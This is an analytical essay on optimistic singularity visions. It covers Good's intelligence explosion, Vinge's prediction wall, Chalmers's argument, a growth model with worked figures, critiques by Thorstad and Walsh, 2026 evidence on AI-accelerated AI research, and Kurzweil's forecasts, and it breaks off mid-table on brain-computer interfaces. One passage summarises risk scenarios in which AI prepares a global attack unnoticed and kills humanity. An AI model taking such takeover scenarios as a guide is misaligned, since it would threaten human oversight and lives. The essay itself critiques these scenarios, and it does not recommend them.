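# Optimistic visions of the technological singularity: mind uploading, the end of work, and how much detail they contain

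## What is meant by a singularity, and by a detailed account of one

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence causes change so fast or so deep that ordinary forecasting fails. Mathematicians were discussing something like it in the 1950s, and by late 2026 AI researchers were arguing about whether it might begin before the end of the decade.

People who look forward to a singularity usually also hope that disease will end, paid work will become optional, minds will run on computers, and humanity will turn into something more than human. People who dread it expect humans to lose control of the machines or die out. Both groups rely on the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it.

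The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no sensible value, as 1/x has none when x is zero. Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, his obituary of a fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not go on. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge considered minds greater than human to be the defining feature of the singularity.

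### Three claims under one word

Vinge's sense of "singularity" is one of several in use, and people switch between them without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its dangers, sorted these uses into three schools and described a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

The modest claim about accelerating change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much the near future will change. Something that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty, so the second decade adds far more than the first. The strong claim is that the growth curves are smooth enough to predict dates from them, including the date of human-level AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

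"Singularity" can also mean a prediction horizon. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in things they could not know. The modest claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds will be stranger than most science fiction, and the strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did.

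An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round making the next faster or larger. Yudkowsky's modest claim is that such a loop exists once technology can improve on human intelligence. The strong claim depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement sets off on average. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit.

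More recent work by the research organisation Forethought divides the loop into three parts: AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that produces the chips. Forethought expects automation to reach software first and chip production last. Delays are also shortest for software and longest for chip production, since training a new model is much quicker than building a chip factory. An explosion might need only the software improvements, or better chips too, or all three. Even people who take these possibilities seriously disagree about how likely they are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode published by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion that makes AI better than every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

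The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. This contradicts the horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts, and the explosion claim, under which progress should have left the old curve behind decades earlier. Definitions still often combine these claims. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter by the futurist David Wood, defines the singularity as a radical break in history, set off by AI more intelligent than humans, lasting a decade at most, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

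How much detail a reader can fairly demand depends on which claim a writer holds. A writer who predicts dates by extrapolating a curve should provide the data behind it. One who expects an intelligence explosion should explain how machines would repeatedly improve themselves. One who strictly holds that nobody can predict what follows the singularity doesn't need to describe it.

### Becoming more than human

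Self-transcendence is the idea that humanity can use its own technology to become something more than human. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first head of UNESCO, gave an influential but milder early version of it in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015). He wrote that the human species can, "if it wishes, transcend itself" as a whole, where previously only scattered individuals had done so. He argued that humans are the only species that understands evolution, and that their actions now determine its direction on Earth whether they like it or not. Because most people develop only a small fraction of their potential, he thought the first task was to explore human nature as thoroughly as earlier explorers mapped the globe.

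Huxley proposed mostly social means: better education, towns that are not ugly, a policy to slow population growth, and techniques of spiritual development. Huxley suggested that people could learn a technique for mystical ecstasy, as they do for tennis. None of the proposals involved computers. Huxley also expected people to remain human, and gave the definition "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

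Transhumanism now means the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a short web history, credits Huxley with the word but traces the modern sense to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, Dejan Grba (2025) describes a movement interested in longer lives, expanded cognition, cyborgs and digital simulants. The modern sense no longer requires what Huxley called "man remaining man". In Wood's summary of Kurzweil, people after the singularity will be primarily technological, with perhaps some biological aspects.

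Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The proposed method, whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain, build a model of it and run the model. A post-work society is one in which most people do not need paid work to live well, though jobs may still exist.

### The complaint

A common complaint about these hopes is that enthusiasts describe the outcome but not how it would come about or what daily life would be like, while those who warn of disaster describe the steps leading to it. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) made this complaint about enthusiasts in *Handing over humanity*. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and kept meeting people who regarded handing control of humanity to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Given the dangers that AI's own makers describe, Teslo had expected "a clearer account of the positive future", but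 found scarcely any satisfying answer to questions such as how people would remain useful to one another once machines had permanently displaced their labour. The most concrete account of a handover that Teslo could point to was *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

*AI 2027*, an earlier work by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the obvious example for the other half of the complaint. One of its two endings is a risk scenario, a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could lead to disaster, in this case human extinction in 2030. But in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues that the steps are missing where they matter most. Kaveh says such scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". They mostly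 don't explain how the machines haul enough material around the world to build their own civilisation, or prepare a global attack without anyone noticing.

Sasha Mudd makes the opposite complaint in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, a magazine essay of September 2026. Mudd argues that people can picture nuclear war by its mushroom clouds, whereas losing control of a superintelligence is an abstraction that reaches the public in talk of probabilities and alignment failures. Utopia, by contrast, seems "all too richly imagined". But nearly all of Mudd's examples are outcomes, without an account of how to reach them: cured diseases, the disappearance of work, escape from Earth, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, speaking of uploading his brain to the cloud. Mudd and Teslo could therefore both be right, since people can imagine good futures vividly without having worked out much of the detail.

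Both camps may be vague. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. Its examples include nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture a star's energy), which tend to feature in hopeful futures, but also super bioweapons. Grba blames loose terms such as AGI and singularity for both alarm and utopianism. All of these are judgements from reading and conversation. None of the five writers set out a standard of detail and applied it to both hopeful and fearful works, so the complaint remains unresolved.

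Enthusiasts can argue from Vinge's wall that it is unfair to ask them to describe life after the singularity, because nobody can see past it. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, David Chapman (2026) accepts the wall but thinks this defence covers too much. (A eucatastrophe is a sudden turn that averts doom.) Chapman writes that what a superintelligence would do may be beyond us, but people who survive and remain human will not be very different, and we can imagine what they might do. It is therefore fair to ask what their daily life would be like, at least in futures without uploading.

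Epoch AI has a separate method for the technology, which is to ask whether a billion AIs, each only as good as the top human experts, could build a given device within a few years. If they could, a billion cleverer AIs could too, and nobody has to know how the cleverer ones think. If they probably could not, people can discuss which extra abilities would make the difference. The method needs a specific device, stated assumptions about the AIs, and an estimate of the time or resources they would need. Epoch AI could think of only one public example with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

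### Six questions

Operational detail is the information in a vision about mechanism, sequence, quantities, actors, daily life and signs of failure. Each can be phrased as a question, and a plan for a railway between two towns 60 kilometres apart provides example answers.

1. By what mechanism? Electric motors turn steel wheels on steel rails. Steel slips on steel, so the route has to avoid steep hills.
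2. In what order, and by when? Surveyors go first, then come land purchases, bridges, track and signals. Test trains run in year five and passengers travel in year six.
3. In what quantities? Double track over that distance takes 240 kilometres of rail. The plan also gives the number of trains, the workforce and the cost.
4. Through which actors and institutions? Parliament grants the power to buy land, banks lend the money, a company builds the line, and an inspector decides whether it may open.
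5. What is an ordinary day like? A nurse catches the 7.12, stands as far as the second stop, and is on the ward by eight.
6. What would show the vision to be failing? After two years the company still lacks half the land, say, or the tunnel advances three metres a day when the schedule needs ten.

Huxley's essay does better on these questions than its lofty tone suggests, but only partly. It includes a mechanism of sorts, in the schools and the spiritual training, and an order of events in which people first explore human possibilities, then spread the knowledge, and finally live through the unrest as people refuse to put up with stunted lives. But it has no dates or numbers, and it doesn't say who would carry out the "concerted policy" on population. It does worst on the last question, because Huxley predicted that the change would begin unpleasantly and destroy existing institutions before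 it did any good, so early trouble would look the same whether the plan was working or failing.

A vision can be valuable even if it leaves most of the list blank. Epoch AI's best example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived an equation for the motion of a rocket in 1903. He calculated that the exhaust from liquid hydrogen and oxygen would be fast enough for the rocket to escape Earth's gravity, while the exhaust from gunpowder would not. His work filled in the mechanism and the quantities. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and the failed attempts at this kind of futurism might outnumber them.

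A detailed account can still be wrong, and each added detail is another chance for error. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 35%. The engineer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), made this kind of complaint about the plan that Teslo singled out as concrete. *AI 2040* includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean. Hotz, whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, listed problems the picture leaves out, such as suppliers who ship the wrong part, chips that warp in the oven, and the three months it takes to make a chip. "Did you consider the barnacles?" he asked. The question is fair, but he could ask it only because *AI 2040* was specific enough to put a data centre in the ocean.

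## Good and Vinge: machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

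Good gave more detail than this famous passage suggests, but mostly about an earlier stage. Much of his nearly sixty-page essay is about how to build the first machine, especially how a network modelled on the brain might store and recall meanings. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at 100 billion pounds, and Good suggested, half in jest, that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses. He said very little about the explosion itself, who would own the machines, or how anyone would live alongside them.

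Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine can be a better designer than any human and still improve on itself by less each time. The process then dies out, as in Yudkowsky's example where each improvement leads to only 0.9 further improvements on average.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

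1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something like a war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building the next machine.

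For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that unguided evolution produced intelligence. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can extend, such as writing better programs, extending it should produce AI+. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method in this way. The third premise relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can then make a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also discussed uploading as a way for people to join such machines.

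### A model of the explosion

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, t is time in years, and k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p measures how strongly the current level affects the speed of further improvement. If p is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and I reaches infinity on a definite date.

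If p = 2, I = 1 at the start and k = 0.5 a year, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.5t). The level is 2 after one year, 4 after eighteen months and 8 after twenty-one months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. At two years the denominator is zero, and the curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Other values of p, with the same start and the same k, give these levels:

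| p | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

Chalmers's thesis gives p = 1 if every generation of machines takes equally long to design the next, and p = 2 if the machines work faster in proportion to their intelligence.

No physical system can follow the p = 2 curve to its end, because energy, heat and the speed of light set limits that the equation leaves out. The fourth doubling would have to take about six weeks, half of Hotz's three months for making a chip. Better software might keep growth on the curve for a while, but the thirty-first doubling would have to take about three hundredths of a second.

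Such a curve failed to predict world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to past growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Even if machine intelligence levelled off at a thousand times the human level, Good would still have been right about nearly everything that matters to humans. Physical limits only rule out growth beyond some point, and the dispute is about whether AI would get anywhere near that point.

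### Thorstad, Walsh and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect the growth predicted to follow. Most advocates assume growth faster than a doubling every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs a great deal of evidence, and that Chalmers provides very little. Chalmers's main example is that Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person in design ability, helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad points out that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy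 discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to do what he did.

Thorstad's best evidence concerns diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put in far more money and labour as the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

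He also doubts that more computing power brings proportionately more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. This is a fair challenge, though it partly depends on the choice of scale. A steady rise in a chess rating can also be described as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, p has no definite value until somebody defines the units of I.

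The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised related objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argued that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess, and that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He saw nothing special about the human level that would make progress take off once machines passed it. He also expected diminishing returns and thought that intelligence might have fundamental limits.

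Good can answer the dog objection, since his machine is already a better designer than any human before the explosion starts. The human level could matter for a similar reason, because it is roughly where machines can take over the work of the people who build them. The point about improving one's own ability is harder to answer. Chalmers recognised that he can replace "intelligence" with any capacity that can be used to increase itself, but he then has to show that such a capacity exists and that other abilities grow along with it.

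In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the most useful reply to the argument from diminishing returns. They reject Good's "unquestionably" and agree that existing knowledge usually makes new discoveries harder. But they separate that effect from a second one, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. The combined strength of the two effects works like p, with the same threshold at 1. Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips come from industries where the products did little of the research, so they are good evidence about the first effect but hardly any about the second.

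Bottlenecks are still a problem. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues list possible bottlenecks, including human judgement, data and the chips needed for experiments. Any of these could make p fall as AI improves, so an explosion might begin and then stall.

### What the 2026 evidence says about p

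When Thorstad published, the argument was mostly about the future, but by late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted that September, reports that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put the verb in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It needs some care because Anthropic used ratings from its own models to work out the share, and people still supervised the work.

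Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes something like this in programming at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of the code. And the share could have risen partly because staff delegated more, without any change in what the models could do. To learn about p, we would need to know how much each improvement in the models speeds up the next one.

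METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic to look for the speed-up directly. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also saw no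 bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Thorstad, at least for the near future, but his argument was about many rounds of improvement and METR looked ahead only a year.

A doubling of pace can also come from a rise in k while p stays the same. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread of comments begun that year and still going in late 2026, suggests how. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason step by step, when AI agents were not yet much help with research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-off benefit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this reading fairly well. Epoch AI tried several curves, including one that heads for infinity, on four measures of capability. Two straight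 lines with a break between them fitted best on three of the four, whereas a curve with p above 1 should keep bending.

The steepest change appears in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. In METR's analysis of these figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

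An intelligence explosion might begin like that, but a company catching up might look the same. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power to apply it to. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports this worry and doubts it in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

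Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader indexes of capability did not show the same break in trend. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

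AI progress has sped up, and AI is very probably part of the reason, but we can't tell from the 26% or the sevenfold change whether p is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a general reason for this. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. In the table, p = 0.9 and p = 1.1 give levels of 2.6 and 2.9 after two years, a much smaller difference than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic. Eight years later the levels are 58 and 1,024.

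Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the feedback had passed the threshold. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff, surveyed about another recent model, reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, or roughly three-fifths of the required 15%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point was probably growing during that time. The best guess from this calculation is that p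 was below 1 and rising.

This p may also apply to something narrower than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but improves more slowly at other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An explosion limited to checkable tasks could still transform mathematics and software, but the resulting AI would fall far short of Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything.

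### How much Vinge's wall hides

Vinge took up Good's argument in 1993 and added his own claim about prediction, the "opaque wall". He thought greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that our models of the future would stop working soon afterwards.

Vinge described the period before the singularity in some detail. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, people could become closely linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He expected automation to spread to higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached. If the singularity failed to arrive, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because nobody had managed to automate its design, and there would be very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Neither Good nor Chalmers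 gave such a clear sign of failure to watch for.

Even on a very explosive curve, machine intelligence stays fairly close to its starting level for much of the time before the singularity. In the worked case with p = 2, it has only doubled halfway to the point where it becomes infinite, and it reaches ten times its starting level with a tenth of the time left. People would still be paying rent and voting during most of that period. A writer who expects an explosion can therefore be vague about what follows it, but should still explain who owns the machines before then and what happens to the people whose jobs they take.

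If nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, nobody can predict that it would create a utopia or that it would kill everyone. Vinge treated human extinction as one possibility among others. A pessimist might answer with Yudkowsky's chess example, in which you can predict that Deep Blue will beat you without predicting its moves. But you can do so only because you know that Deep Blue is trying to win. Anyone who predicts extinction needs a similar assumption about what the superintelligence is trying to do, and an optimist can make a different assumption and predict abundance with equal confidence. Each has to defend that assumption, even without predicting the steps the superintelligence would take.

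How much of a singularity someone could follow also depends on whether they are inside it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considered a society of minds running on computers that get faster and faster. An outsider, still in a human body, would see the society do a year's thinking in a day, then in a minute, and would soon be unable to follow any of it. An insider would notice no acceleration, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together, but the outside world would seem to slow down. Hutter distinguished this speedup from a growth in intelligence, which insiders might well notice.

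The wall that Vinge described mostly limits what people outside the group of fast minds can foresee. They can't predict what will happen among the fast minds, but they can still say something about their own meals, neighbours and government, which is why Chapman thought it fair to ask about people who remain human. For those who join the fast minds, there is no single point at which the future becomes unpredictable. Their later generations may become too strange for us to imagine, but the first would be people much like us, and a writer who offers readers a place among them should be able to say something about their first few years.

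## Kurzweil: exponential progress and joining the brain to the cloud

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would pass the Turing test before the end of the 2020s, meaning that judges exchanging text messages with them could not tell them from people. Billions of tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would then connect human minds to machine intelligence, and the singularity would follow around 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). In that book, the link would connect the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to extra "virtual neurons" running on computers in the cloud. He expects the added part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part in the 2030s, and to extend the mind millions of times over by 2045.

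Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor, because his curves get very steep but never reach infinity, unlike the p = 2 curve. He thinks the change will look like a rupture only to people who haven't joined their brains to the cloud. Those who have will think fast enough to keep up, much like Hutter's insiders.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates depend on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. His main measure is how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on this measure, and Kurzweil has since extended the chart to 2023.

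Kurzweil forecasts by extending the past trend in how much computing a dollar buys. In his 2024 book, the doubling time is about 16 months. At that rate, a dollar should buy about 33,000 times as much computing after 20 years (15 doublings, or 2^15 = 32,768). The same rate gives an increase of about 11,600-fold over the 18 years from 2005 to 2023 (13.5 doublings), which is close to the 11,200-fold increase Kurzweil reports.

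Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one stalls, as every technology eventually does. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil (2010) explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they came under pressure to find a replacement. He expects three-dimensional chips to succeed flat ones in the same way. The Nautilus article *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* criticizes him for ignoring the dead ends in the history of technology, but his theory allows for them as long as another technology is ready to take over.

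Pressure alone doesn't guarantee a replacement, though. Plenty of passengers would pay for faster flights, yet airliners cross the Atlantic at about the speed they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil's better argument is that handling one bit of information takes hardly any matter or energy, so computing is still far from its physical limits, which he expects it to reach late this century. Airliners are more constrained because they have to push a lot of air out of the way. Thorstad argues that chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Kurzweil's law already includes rising investment, so this is a smaller problem than it seems, but investment can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

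Kurzweil used to claim more for his law. In 2001 he wrote that the rate of growth was itself growing, with the doubling time falling from three years in the period before 1950 to two years and then to one. His 2005 book also had computing power per dollar doubling about every year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought 262,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is 23 times the increase he now reports. By 2024 he was telling Science Friday that computing had made "the same shift in exponential terms every year for 81 years", which describes ordinary exponential growth. That steady trend has held up remarkably well, but without the acceleration he described in 2001.

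Kurzweil also applies the law to progress in general. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This claim is much shakier, because progress has no unit comparable to calculations per dollar. His evidence is fifteen lists of milestones, running from the early universe to modern technology, in which the gaps get steadily shorter. But compilers of such lists know recent history in more detail, so a list drawn up in 1500 would probably also have shown the gaps getting shorter.

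### What cheaper computing buys

Kurzweil notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005. Over roughly the same period, American life expectancy rose by less than two years. Cheap sequencing lets doctors see which genes a patient has, but researchers still have to work out what the genes do, find a drug that helps, and wait to see whether patients get better.

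Kurzweil hopes that medicine is turning into an information technology, as scientists learn to design treatments on computers and test them on simulated biology. If the simulations became good enough to replace most clinical trials, medicine would speed up. Until then, finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however cheap computing gets. Kurzweil hopes for what he calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports that he takes 80 pills a day to improve his chances of getting there.

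One of Kurzweil's medical forecasts has already failed. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought five to ten years was more realistic, because blocking a single gene in fat cells already had this effect in mice. No such drug arrived in that time. A big advance in treating obesity did come before Watson's date, but later than Kurzweil's and by a different mechanism. Drugs such as semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, imitate a gut hormone and make people want to eat less.

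His economic forecasts did worse. In the 2001 essay he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a think-tank post, compares this with actual growth from 2002 to 2024, which exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but about seven years after the essay the United States entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

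Kurzweil replies that official statistics miss most of the gains because they count what people pay. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a phone with hundreds of thousands of times its power adds a few hundred dollars to national output. He also estimates the value of free services from the time people spend on them. About 186 million American adults used social media in 2020, and he assumes each spent 35 minutes a day on Facebook. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time is worth $287 billion a year.

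This calculation assumes that people would otherwise have been earning money during those 35 minutes, which is doubtful for most evening leisure. Free entertainment isn't new either, and the 1965 statistics also left out most of the value of television. The missing value can explain why measured growth didn't speed up only if it is growing much faster than it used to. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that each further tenfold improvement in computing is worth less to people than the one before. FAI also points out that if Kurzweil is right, an AI boom consisting mostly of free services would do little to pay for pensions and health care, because governments can't easily tax enjoyment.

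Kurzweil expects machines to match the brain's "emotional and moral intelligence", but there is no trend in wisdom to extrapolate. Nobody knows how many calculations good judgement takes, or whether more calculations would improve it. He accepts that his law of accelerating returns covers only information technologies, and gives the date of peace in the Middle East as an example of something it can't predict.

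### Robots in the capillaries

The brain-to-cloud link is the most original part of Kurzweil's vision and the furthest from anything that exists. He hasn't settled on a size for the tiny robots it relies on. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, he described scanning robots as big as blood cells, but in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he said the robots that link brains to computers are "the size of molecules". A red blood cell is about seven thousandths of a millimetre across, thousands of times wider than a small molecule. The larger size is easier to believe because each robot needs a sensor, a transmitter and a power source.

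Travelling through the bloodstream would bring the robots close to the neurons without surgery, because nearly every neuron in the brain lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. But capillaries are so narrow that red blood cells squeeze through in single file, and a robot the size of a red blood cell could block the flow if it stopped to work. The capillary wall, which keeps most foreign material out of the brain, would also separate the robot from the neurons. The robot would have to sense and stimulate neurons through the wall or push a probe across it.

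Existing brain-computer interfaces, devices that carry signals between the nervous system and a computer, give some idea of the distance left to cover. These are three of the leading ones from 2025 and early 2026:

| Device | Position | Electrodes | Direction | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | threads in the motor cortex | 1,024 | reads | 21 by January 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | a vein beside the motor cortex | 16 | reads | 10 in its first two trials |
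| Science Corporation PRIMA | under the retina | 378 | writes | 38 in a trial published in 2025 |

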